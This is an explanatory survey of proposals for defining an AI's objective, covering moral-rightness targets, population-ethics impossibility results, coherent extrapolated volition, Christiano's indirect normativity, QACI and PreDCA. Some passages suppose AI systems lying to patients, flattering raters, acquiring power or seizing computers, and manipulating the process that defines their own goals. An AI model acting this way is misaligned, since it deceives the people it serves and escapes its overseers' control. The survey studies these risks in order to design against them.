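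This view is attractive because designers don't have to solve ethics first. Bostrom notes that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even someone who had picked the right theory could get the details wrong. A hedonist, for example, would have to decide whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. Designers who permanently installed their current convictions would also install any moral mistakes they hadn't noticed. In case there are no moral facts to find, Bostrom suggests a fallback, such as having the machine shut itself down or pursue what humanity would want after idealised reflection.

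Compared with that fallback, aiming at moral rightness spares the designers some awkward choices, such as whose wishes count and how much agreement to require. It would also work even if humanity's idealised wishes turned out to be odious. But the designers still need the machine to understand "morally right", a phrase philosophers disagree about how to analyse. Bostrom thought general language ability might be enough for this. Language models now use the phrase fluently, though, as *Justice After Identity* warns, fluency doesn't prove moral reliability.

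A machine that found the true moral theory and followed it could still be a disaster for people. Suppose the theory says that the only right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the machine would replace everyone with more efficient hardware.

Bostrom proposes a less demanding variant, in which the machine would choose the morally permissible action that best fits humanity's idealised wishes. It would shut down if moral realism were false or the instruction had no clear meaning. How much this helps depends on which moral theory is true. If morality is a short list of prohibitions, a household robot has many permissible ways to spend an evening, and people's wishes can determine which one it chooses. If the only permissible act is the best one, the robot may have to sell the furniture and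 give the money to a malaria charity.

Bostrom proposes a compromise for the pleasure-maximising case. The machine could convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to people, and a hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. He says he would be inclined to choose this, even though the theory counts it as impermissible. Anyone who agrees is giving weight to something besides moral rightness, and that weight cannot be derived from moral facts alone.

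### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

A derived utility function also has to rank outcomes consistently, which sometimes means rejecting a judgement that seems obvious. The clearest examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley uses them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* to argue that machines making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense.

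Parfit's "mere addition" problem compares three populations. In A, 100 people live at welfare 10. B contains the same 100 people, plus 100 others at welfare 1, whose lives are modest but worth living. C contains 200 people, all at welfare 6.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| B: 100 at 10, 100 at 1 | 1,100 | 5.5 | 1 |
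| C: 200 at 6 | 1,200 | 6 | 6 |

B seems no worse than A, because it only adds people who are glad to be alive. C seems better than B, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. These judgements imply that C is better than A, but many people think A is better because everyone in it has a much better life than anyone in C. No utility function $u$ can satisfy all three judgements, because they require $u(A) \leq u(B) < u(C) < u(A)$.

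With these numbers it isn't hard to give up the preference for A, but the same two steps can be repeated. Each round doubles the population by adding people at welfare 1, then levels everyone to half a point above the new average. This gives 400 people at 4, then 800 at 3, then 1,600 at 2.5. If the newcomers start closer to zero and the gains from levelling are smaller, the sequence ends in a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and anyone who maximises total welfare has to accept it.

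Maximising average welfare avoids that problem but has a worse implication. Adding 100 people at welfare 8 to population A lowers the average from 10 to 9. Adding one person in torment, at welfare −50, lowers it only to about 9.4, so the average view ranks adding the tormented person above adding the 100 people. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six such defects, which include these two.

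Eckersley argues that learning from people leads to the same problem, because supervisors who hold all three judgements will make choices that form the same cycle. A reward model gives each outcome a single number, so it can't represent a cycle. The problem therefore affects preference data as much as a derivation from moral theory. It arises in present decisions as well as ones about the distant future, because a system that allocates doctors' time and hospital money trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

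The theorems are less of a problem for moral realism. A realist can say that one of the judgements is false, just as mathematicians give up an intuition when a proof contradicts it. Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley argues that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine when there is so little agreement about which judgement to give up.

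Eckersley's alternative is an uncertain objective. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must be uncertain. If only A and C were unranked, the judgements about B would still imply that C is better than A. The machine could instead rank C above B and treat A as incomparable with both.

The other version assigns probabilities to the rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 1/3 or higher. For a cycle of $n$ comparisons, the bound is $1/n$.

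Uncertainty avoids the contradiction, but the machine still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and he admits that none of these is ideal. A machine that swaps freely between incomparable plans could also swap C for A and then A for B, ending with a plan it ranks below C. To avoid this, it would need to remember the options it had given up.

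Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, while agents uncertain about their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither. The second seems doubtful, because resources and control are useful for many different goals, so a machine that is unsure which goal is right still has a reason to acquire them.

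### A floor of objective goals

If no complete ranking is safe to install, perhaps reason can supply a minimum. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a non-negotiable floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints on how a system may pursue it. When a system can't help without violating a constraint, it can refuse. Above the floor, it adapts to local conventions and reasonable disagreements, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

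They argue that human preferences often work against these goals. Raters reward agreement over correction, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. Some widely held views also conflict with fair and predictable rules. In one survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They were describing how things work more than how they want them to work, but a system trained to give locally popular advice might still help people pay bribes.

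The honesty constraint has a practical purpose. A system that optimises only for health would learn to lie to patients, because overstating how well a treatment works can make them more likely to take it. Kazeev and Phan rule out such lies whatever their benefits. They are less strict about persuasion, allowing a system to draft a sales pitch but not to invent a testimonial. They describe the exact level of strictness as a compromise with what users will accept.

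Their main argument for the floor's objectivity is that each part has an external benchmark. Forecasting scores can measure accuracy, for instance, and a model's own probabilities can show whether its statements are sincere. This makes the goals measurable, but it doesn't explain why a machine should pursue them, since an arbitrary goal like increasing the number of paperclips in a warehouse is measurable too.

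Kazeev and Phan also argue that the four goals are preconditions for almost any other goal, which gives them "an objectivity of means, not of ends". This argument works for accuracy and competence, since nearly every agent does better with true beliefs and effective plans, but it works less well for honesty. A fraudster needs to know the victim's bank balance but does best if the victim is deceived. Similarly, an agent can benefit from breaking laws that everyone else obeys. Kazeev and Phan accept that honesty and lawfulness are not guaranteed to emerge in this way, and that committing to external benchmarks is a "tradition-bound choice".

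So the floor is mostly chosen, though people have good reasons to choose it. It is also incomplete as an objective, because a system that met all four standards would still need someone to tell it what to do. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits for requests that are lawful but harmful, and they let the user's goal determine which outcomes count as competent.

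## Defining the objective as the outcome of idealised human reflection

A system that met every standard on Kazeev and Phan's list would still need someone to give it a goal, and people are often wrong about what they want. As a fallback in case there are no moral facts to find, Bostrom proposed having a machine pursue what humanity would want after idealised reflection. To make this a formal pointer, designers have to define "what people would want" in terms a machine can use.

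### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He decides to take box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box B Fred's *volition*, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

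Finding a person's volition can take as little as correcting one false belief, but Yudkowsky's full proposal goes further. He wants a machine to act on what humanity would want if everyone "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week of thought he would find an easy way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. In another, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Suppose Fred's mind-state shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a later explanation of the idea, gives a milder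 example in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, apparently out of kindness, but would change their mind if they saw how much of their motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

The extrapolation includes the condition about growing up together because people form their values partly by arguing with and imitating one another. Extrapolating each person as if they made every decision alone would miss this.

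Philosophers have long discussed similar ideas, such as ideal observer theories, which hold that an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it, and that the approval is what makes it right. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend the related family of ideal preference theories as a starting point for machine ethics. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't depend on any such theory being true. He doubts that any moral argument would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, but if there is one, the extrapolated people would accept it and the machine would act on it.

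Extrapolation may not give a clear answer, and Yudkowsky names three problems it can run into. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short when Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside it. It is much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, because he would need years of education before he could say what an AI's code should look like, and the code he wrote would depend on the education he got.

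*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, provided that these have little spread or muddle and that no strong disagreement opposes them. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

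### Why this is a description and not yet a definition

Yudkowsky gives no formula for any of these quantities, and formulas that fit his description of coherence can give different results. Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 mildly want the street lamps off at midnight but contradict themselves about it, while 10 strongly and consistently want them on. One formula multiplies the strength of each preference by its consistency, say 1 × 0.2 for each person in the larger group and 5 × 0.9 for each person in the smaller one. The totals are 12 for off and 45 for on, so the lamps stay on. If the formula also caps strength at 1, the total for on falls to 9 and the lamps go off.

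The extrapolation is even less specified. The machine takes Fred's brain-state and whatever else it knows, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. Yudkowsky calls this missing step the *dynamic*, and admits that naming it achieves little, because the same name could be given to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He expected developers to teach a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate, because he thought writing an ordinary program to do it was hopeless.

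He also intended the programmers' version to be only an *initial dynamic*, whose main task is to work out which procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one. If people's volitions turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. The proposal therefore tolerates mistakes better than a fixed list of moral principles, which has no way to correct its own errors.

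Yudkowsky acknowledges that different initial dynamics might settle on different final ones, each endorsed by the people it extrapolates. For example, extrapolating the members of a household separately might produce solitary people who endorse separate extrapolation, while extrapolating them together might produce sociable people who endorse doing it together. Asking the extrapolated people which procedure was right would then confirm whichever one the programmers had picked.

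Two days after finishing the first version, he decided that his rules about coherence might not belong in the initial dynamic, because requiring compromise could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace.

### Christiano's mathematical definition

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to supply the missing mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying an objective through a process that would find it. Christiano's process involves one person instead of all humanity, and it has four steps.

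The first is to collect detailed data about a real person, such as a recording of how their brain responds to what it sees and hears. The second is to define a model of that person as the simplest system that matches the data, as *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, explains. If $D$ is the recording and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits, the model can be written as

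$$H=\underset{p}{\arg\min}\ \{\,|p| : p \text{ reproduces } D\,\}$$

Many programs will match the recording but disagree about situations outside it, so choosing between them requires a rule. A simplicity prior weights each program $p$ by $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits, so the shortest matching program gets the most weight. A program 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth as much weight.

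In the third step, the definition places this model in a hypothetical environment where it has vast computing power and can make copies of itself. It can spend centuries thinking, running experiments and arguing with its copies. The fourth step takes whatever the model finally decides on as the utility function:

$$U=\text{the output of } H \text{ after deliberating in environment } E$$

Nobody has to carry out the deliberation for it to define the objective. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, compares the proposal to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. The definition fixes $n$ exactly, and a mathematician can estimate it well even though nobody can compute it. A machine would likewise treat the output of the deliberation as a fixed quantity to estimate.

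Suppose a household robot has this objective, defined using a model of a resident called Ana, and must decide whether to throw away her old letters. It assigns a 90% probability that the deliberating Ana would score keeping them at 0.8 and throwing them out at 0.3, and a 10% probability that she would score keeping them at 0.4 and throwing them out at 0.6. The expected scores are 0.76 for keeping the letters and 0.33 for throwing them out, so the robot keeps them. What the modelled Ana would answer is a mathematical fact, but the robot handles its uncertainty about it the same way it would handle uncertainty about an empirical fact, such as tomorrow's weather.

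The great advantage of this approach is that designers don't have to decide whether moral realism is true or what counts as a mistaken preference, because the deliberator can spend centuries on those questions. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's design to a rival one for this reason.

Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without any caveats wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. He also said that nobody should want to run an AI with these values. The proposal is still useful because it is precise enough for critics to identify exactly which step fails.

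### What the definition leaves open

The second step may fail to isolate a person. A few months earlier, Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the simplest way to specify someone's behaviour is essentially to describe the universe. Suppose a self-contained model of Ana's brain takes a trillion bits, while the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and Ana's location within it together take a million. The simplicity prior will overwhelmingly favour the shorter description. That description reproduces everything in the recording, but it provides no obvious way to give Ana a different experience, which the third step requires. The simplest match could also be a simulation that some other agent is running.

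A different objection, from the essay on value-loading, is that someone must choose whose brain to model, at what point in their life to start, what environment to give them and how long to let them think. Any of these choices could change the result, and each is in effect a moral judgement that the designers hoped to avoid. Even deciding whether to model hunger is difficult. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but having been hungry may be part of why people care about others who are hungry.

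*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* concedes that the choices might not matter if nearly every careful thinker would reach the same conclusion given enough time, but doubts this enough not to bet the future on it. One reason for doubt is that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their environment and on the status games they are playing, as the commenter who liked the design's neutrality also observed. A deliberator alone with a few thousand copies of themselves is in a very strange environment. Christiano's proposal therefore still lets the designers influence the answer, though it makes their influence easier to see than the phrase "what people would want" does.

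Another worry is that a machine that needs to run the deliberation to learn the answer might seize every computer it can reach to do so. Defenders reply that it only needs to reason about the likely output. Christiano hoped that humans could already see roughly where such a process would lead, and that a machine as intelligent as a human therefore could too. That seems plausible for obvious cases, like whether Ana would endorse killing everyone, but less so for the details that a powerful optimiser would have to get right.

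### Whether the machine could influence the deliberator

A reader of Christiano's post raised an objection that he thought counted fairly strongly against the whole approach. The deliberator has vast computing power and wants to choose a definition of the utility function that the real machine will handle well. One way to do this is to predict what the machine would do with each candidate. But then the machine's choices affect the prediction, which affects the definition the deliberator chooses. The machine can't send a signal to the deliberator, who is only hypothetical, but it could still reason that by being the kind of machine that behaves in a certain way, it gets a certain utility function.

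Suppose the machine would cooperate fully if given an objective that is very easy to satisfy, but would cause trouble if given any other. A deliberator who predicts this might settle for the easy objective, and the machine would then have influenced the choice of its own objective.

Christiano replied that the machine can't control a deliberator who doesn't listen to it. The process should take no input from the machine and should produce its output without simulating it, just as the deliberator should avoid running any other dangerous AI. Once wise and powerful enough, the deliberator could choose to study the machine safely. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the definition's safety depend on the deliberator's good behaviour. Nobody outside can enforce this over several simulated centuries, and a curious person with unlimited computing power will have many opportunities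 to run something dangerous.

About a decade later, Christiano defined utility differently in work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. His first main reason was that an AI capable enough to acquire power might still be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as his earlier one. His second was that the earlier definition depended on hypothetical people who lived in circumstances quite unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions.

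In the newer version, the people whose judgements matter live in the real world, or in futures the AI could bring about, and their AI protects them while they think. Present people can pass a judgement on to later people, who can do the same. The AI only has to predict ordinary human behaviour and the kinds of future events any power-seeking system would need to predict anyway. Ideally, nobody involved could tell that they were helping to define a utility function.

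A critic of this version noted that the chain might lead to people in very improbable futures, which the AI would have no reason to learn to predict. Another problem is that people may prefer the world they live in. Suppose Ana realises in 2060 that the AI made a bad decision in 2030. If she reports this, the AI will choose a different course in 2030, and Ana as she is in 2060 will never exist. She therefore has a reason to report that all is well. Christiano accepted that the strong form of the proposal probably couldn't work for reasons like this.

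In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano also considered applying idealised judgement directly to actions. He used $U(w)$ for how good he would judge a world $w$ to be after idealised reflection, and $U'(a)$ for the same judgement of an action $a$. A machine that maximises the expected value of $U(w)$ must predict the consequences of its actions itself, whereas with $U'(a)$ the idealised judge predicts them. He was unsure whether $U'(a)$ would be a satisfactory substitute for $U(w)$.

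### Referring to a file instead of a brain

A later proposal, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), scores actions and avoids modelling a brain separately from its surroundings. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson published its mathematics in 2023 at the research organisation Orthogonal. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* describes it as a possible implementation of coherent extrapolated volition.

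Suppose Ana receives a file of random bits and, a week later, saves a second file as her answer. Her actual answer doesn't matter, because the first file is noise. QACI defines the objective by what she would have written if the first file had contained a question, such as a request for a good way to score a machine's actions.

Orthogonal's researchers chose files because they think physical things are harder to define. A definition of "diamond" might stop making sense if the machine adopts a different world model, whereas a long string of bits is the same string under any physics. Leake had also considered PreDCA, a related plan in which the machine infers who its user is and what they want, but found it hard to predict whether the machine would pick out the right part of the user's mind.

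Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, begin with every universe that a program could compute. Each has a starting state $\alpha$, and a rule gives the probability of each later state. To narrow down which universe is ours, the definition uses the question file $q$ and two very large files of "observations", one that exists before the question file and one that its designers produce afterwards. The observations might include the machine's code, an explanation of the plan, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. Universes that don't contain these files get almost no weight.

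The definition uses pairs of programs to find a file in a universe. The program $f$ splits a state of the world into the file and the rest of the state, which Leake and Persson call $\tau$. The program $g$ puts them back together, and it can insert a different file of the same length. This provides a way to change one person's experience inside a description of the whole universe, which Christiano's simplest model lacked.

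Suppose the whole world is the four bits 1011 and the file is 10. One $f$ takes the first two bits as the file and the remaining 11 as everything else, so replacing the file with 01 gives the world 0111. Another $f$ could take the third bit followed by the second as the file, which also gives 10. Replacing that file with 01 gives 1101, a different counterfactual world.

Two features of the definition deal with this ambiguity. Real files would be billions of bits long, so a match by coincidence is extremely unlikely. The definition also favours simple programs. One formula that Leake and Persson suggest divides the weight by four for each extra bit of program length, so a reading that takes two more bits to describe gets a sixteenth of the weight if the running times are equal. A program could contain its own copy of the file and "find" it anywhere, but it would then be about as long as the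 file and have negligible weight.

If $\gamma$ is a way of replacing the file, so that $\gamma(b')$ is the world with file $b'$ in it, its weight has roughly this form:

$$\text{Loc}(\gamma)=\sum_{f,g,\omega}K(f,g)\,\delta(\omega)\;\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{b'}\frac{S(\omega,\gamma(b'))}{T(b')}$$

Here $K$ measures the simplicity of the two programs, $\omega$ is a state of the world that contains the real file, and $\delta(\omega)$ is the weight of that state at the relevant time. The inner sum averages over all $2^n$ possible files of length $n$, and $T$ is the time the programs take to run. $S$ measures how much of their past the real and counterfactual worlds share:

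$$S(\omega,\omega')=\sum_{\omega_1}P(\omega_1)\,P(\omega\mid\omega_1)\,P(\omega'\mid\omega_1)$$

An earlier state with weight 0.5 that leads to each world with probability 0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08. If it leads to the counterfactual world with probability 0.01 instead, it contributes 0.002. This favours worlds where Ana's life up to Monday was the same and only the file differs over worlds where the file differs because earlier events were different.

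The method won't work for most pairs of programs. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, predicts that they will return garbage in nearly all other worlds. The hope is that a method that correctly finds the question will also find the answer often enough to stand out from the noise. The later version lets the searches share information, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop, so the simplicity penalty for that information applies only once.

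### Finding the answer and turning it into a score

The machine knows what the question file contains, but nobody knows in advance what Ana's answer would be. If any string of bits could count as an answer, the definition would find answers everywhere in the counterfactual world. Leake and Persson therefore require a signature. If $\pi$ is the text of the answer and $q'$ is the counterfactual question, the signed file is

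$$\text{Sign}(\pi,q')=\text{Hash}(\pi\,\|\,q')\,\|\,\pi$$

where $\|$ joins two strings and the hash is a function that turns any string into a scrambled one of fixed length. They set that length at $2^{31}$ bits, about 268 megabytes. Ana would compute the hash and put it at the front of her file. A random stretch of memory is very unlikely to begin with the correct hash of whatever follows it.

The signature works only if the hash is slow to compute. Otherwise, a short program $f$ could generate an answer, compute its signature and return the signed answer even in a world where Ana wrote nothing. The definition penalises slow programs, so a slow hash raises the penalty for this kind of forgery.

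The weight of each possible answer is then the total weight of all the ways to find it, signed, in the future of the world with the counterfactual question:

$$\text{QACI}(q')(\pi)=\sum_{\gamma_r}\text{Loc}(\gamma_r)$$

The first question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The definition evaluates Ana's answer as a mathematical expression and keeps it only if the result is a function $u$ that gives every available action a number from 0 to 1. Suppose three answers have weights of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, and the third is a shopping list. The definition discards the third and rescales the other two weights to 2/3 and 1/3. The rescaling ensures that a universe doesn't lose influence just because its answer is hard to find.

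Ana has only a week to work out what a powerful machine should do, but her answer doesn't have to be a finished scoring function. It can be a program that makes further queries, each of which inserts a new question into the same week. She could write down her progress and ask another counterfactual version of herself to continue. A chain of 5,200 such weeks would contain a century of work, though each Ana would know about the earlier work only from the notes. This resembles Christiano's deliberator with copies, except that Ana stays in her ordinary surroundings.

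This removes the need to invent an environment, but the designers still have to choose the person, the week and the first question. Ana can also infer that she is in the counterfactual when she opens a file that should contain noise and finds a readable question. Christiano had hoped his newer version would avoid giving people this kind of knowledge, because it may change how they behave.

The last step combines the scoring functions from every hypothesis $h$ about which universe is real and where the files are. If the combination is a simple average, the score of an action $a$ is

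$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_h w(h)\sum_u Q_h(u)\,u(a)$$

where $w(h)$ is the weight of the hypothesis and $Q_h(u)$ is the rescaled weight of the scoring function $u$ under it. Leake and Persson mark this choice as uncertain, and a small example shows why it matters.

| Action | Score under hypothesis 1 (70%) | Score under hypothesis 2 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish advice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 |
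| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Launch a successor | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 |

The machine launches a successor, although that option ranks last under the more probable hypothesis. The less probable hypothesis determines the choice because its scores are more extreme. This is reasonable if the scores measure how much is at stake, but whoever writes a scoring function chooses its scores and can gain influence by exaggerating them. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which should make threats between scoring functions harder.

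### The unfinished parts and the machine that would use them

Leake and Persson believe that their version fills in most of the critical details. It is much more definite than Yudkowsky's "something complicated", but some of the symbols stand for things that nobody has yet constructed. The most serious example is the hash, which has to be easy enough for people to compute but too hard for the machine, even with "superintelligently clever tricks". Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and confining the machine to ordinary computers. They have no formal way yet to check that neither the machine nor the search programs are computing it. For most functions of this kind, mathematicians also can't currently prove that no clever shortcut exists.

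Other parts are provisional too. The signature length is a guess that "feels" sufficient. The two observation files might be fixed data, or they might fetch information from the internet when the machine looks something up. Leake and Persson also considered tying the definition more closely to the machine, by locating its code or its chosen action, but they weren't sure this would prevent the failures they worried about.

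Even a finished formula would need a machine that tries to maximise it. In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a post under Leake's username, carado (2023) divides the plan into two tasks. The first is to build a formal goal that leads to good worlds when a machine pursues it, and QACI is the leading candidate. The second is to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. The post expresses doubt that the plan would save more than half of possible futures, or perhaps even a tenth.

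In a companion dialogue, Leake describes the simplest such machine. It receives the definition of Score, returns one action, such as a command to run on a computer, and halts. The action would probably be to build and launch a better AI. Because the definition takes no input from the machine, its true value is already fixed and the machine can't alter it. This is close to Christiano's answer to the objection about influence. Orthogonal's researchers add that scoring actions lets a weaker machine do something modest, such as write advice for people to read.

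Leake admits that computing the score exactly would mean simulating the history of the universe, but argues that good guesses are enough. People can guess what a friend is thinking about without such a simulation, and a more intelligent machine should guess better. It could even ask people for help. But because the machine in the dialogue has the score as its only goal, it has to stay in a secure box and can influence the world only through its single action. It therefore can't question Ana before it acts, unless its observation files give it some way to look things up. Its first guess about what she would have written has to be good enough to base a possibly irreversible action on.

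Developers in 2026 train their leading models on text, ratings and rewards, which produces learned tendencies and leaves no place to insert a formal goal. Someone could paste the definition of Score into a prompt and ask a language model to choose the best action. The model might reason about it well, but its reasons for answering would still come from its training, and the formula would only be text in the prompt.

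## Reading the objective off the people who built the machine

QACI's designers have to choose a person, a week and a question, and the person has to write an answer. A machine could instead look for its makers in its world model and infer what they want from how their minds work. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a small research group on the mathematics of agents, proposed this in 2022 as PreDCA (*precursor detection, classification and assistance*).

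For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine works out which programs that universe runs, which of those programs are agents, and which agents caused the machine to exist. It then infers what the relevant agents want and helps them get it. As with QACI, this defines an objective that a capable machine would estimate rather than compute exactly.

### Which programs a universe runs

A household robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning predicts its own observations, such as the next camera image. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel instead use hypotheses that describe the universe from outside, with the robot as one object among many. Each hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what programs output. A universe runs a program if a different output from the program would have meant a different physical world.

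Suppose the thermostat in Ana's hallway turns the boiler on below 18 degrees. This universe runs the thermostat's program, because if the program had output "off" at 15 degrees, the boiler would now be cold. A program that nobody has ever executed could output anything without changing the house. Kosoy and Appel formalize this test as the *bridge transform*, which lets programs' outputs vary freely as long as they stay consistent with what can be inferred about them from the physical facts.

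The test needs real uncertainty about programs' outputs. With ordinary probabilities it fails, because the robot would conclude that every universe runs more or less every program. *Infra-Bayesianism* represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. This lets the robot be uncertain about a program's output without assigning a probability to each possibility.

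Ana's mind also counts as a program that takes in what she senses and outputs what she does. Kosoy and Appel treat value as a property of computations, not of physical states. In their original version, this led to a rule called the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse. Destroying the universe would then be the worst possible outcome, yet people can imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy considered the rule by far the framework's biggest problem and has since proposed a version without it.

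### A measure of agency

The robot still has to distinguish Ana from the thermostat. Kosoy's measure of agency starts from how hard it would be to match a program's performance by luck. If program $G$ follows the policy $\pi^*$, and $\xi$ is a distribution from which other policies are drawn, then for a utility function $U$

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[U(\pi)\geq U(\pi^*)\right]$$

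If one random policy in eight does at least as well as $G$, then $g$ is 3 bits. But any behaviour scores perfectly under a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the measure subtracts $K(U)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The degree of agency of $G$ is the highest value of $g(G\mid U)-K(U)$ over all utility functions, and the probability that $G$ has utility function $U$ is proportional to $2^{g(G\mid U)-K(U)}$.

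Suppose Ana leaves home, turns left, right and right again, and arrives at the bakery. Three junctions with two choices each give eight possible policies, and two of them lead to the bakery. The lengths in the table are assumptions.

| Candidate goal | Policies that do at least as well | $g$ | $K(U)$ | $g-K(U)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the bakery | 2 of 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn left, right, right | 1 of 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

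The second goal fits her behaviour more closely, but describing it takes one bit per turn, so the bakery is twice as probable. With 20 junctions there are 1,048,576 routes. If 16 of them reach the bakery and describing that goal takes 6 bits, the bakery scores 10 and the second goal scores 0, and the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. These odds depend on the programming language used to measure length. If describing the bakery took 12 bits in another language, they would fall to 16 to 1.

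They also depend on $\xi$. A full policy covers every situation Ana could meet, so writing it out may take far more bits than describing her brain. If $\xi$ gave every policy equal weight, the best explanation of Ana would be that she wants to do whatever a brain exactly like hers would do. One version of the measure in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) avoids this by drawing policies from a simplicity prior. A random policy then matches Ana's with probability at least about $2^{-K(\pi^*)}$, where $K(\pi^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that behaves as she does. So $g$ can't be much more than $K(\pi^*)$, and a goal that merely copies her behaviour takes about as many bits to describe as it adds to $g$.

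This is Kosoy's answer to the proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants. But if human values are complex, a penalty on complexity might remove parts of them. Suppose Ana also likes to walk through the park, which only 4 of the 16 bakery routes do, and that adding the park to her goal takes 5 more bits. After one walk through the park, the fuller goal scores $18-11=7$ and the plain one scores 10, so the robot would probably overlook the park. After three such walks from different starting points, the fuller goal scores higher, at $54-11=43$ against $48-6=42$, because the penalty applies only once while each walk adds evidence. Complexity is therefore a smaller problem than it first appears, at least for values that affect many decisions.

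A mistaken belief is harder to handle. Ana might cross the park only because she wrongly thinks a road is closed, so the robot has to infer her beliefs along with her goals. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose she expects rain with probability 0.2, values staying dry at 10, and loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Multiplying each stake by its probability gives 2 in favour of the umbrella and 0.8 against. Someone who expected rain with probability 0.4, valued staying dry at 5, and lost 1.33 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day would get the same two products and make the same choice.

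Kosoy suggests recovering only such products, which seems to be enough for many decisions. A forecast that is four times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one raises the case against the umbrella to 3.2, whichever description of Ana is correct. The robot can therefore correct her decision without knowing exactly how much of it comes from her beliefs and how much from her desires.

The method may not always return a single answer. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, those functions must be nearly equivalent in a precise sense. She later marked the conjecture as false in its original form, though other versions might be true. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour might therefore not be enough to determine all of their goals.

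### Finding the user

In PreDCA, an agent is a *precursor* of the robot if it could have prevented the robot from existing by following a different policy. Ana qualifies if she could have refused to switch it on. The engineers who designed it and their parents also qualify. The definition has a technical gap when a hypothesis implies that Ana was certain to build the robot, because supposing that she didn't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggested also considering less detailed versions of the hypothesis that leave Ana's choice open.

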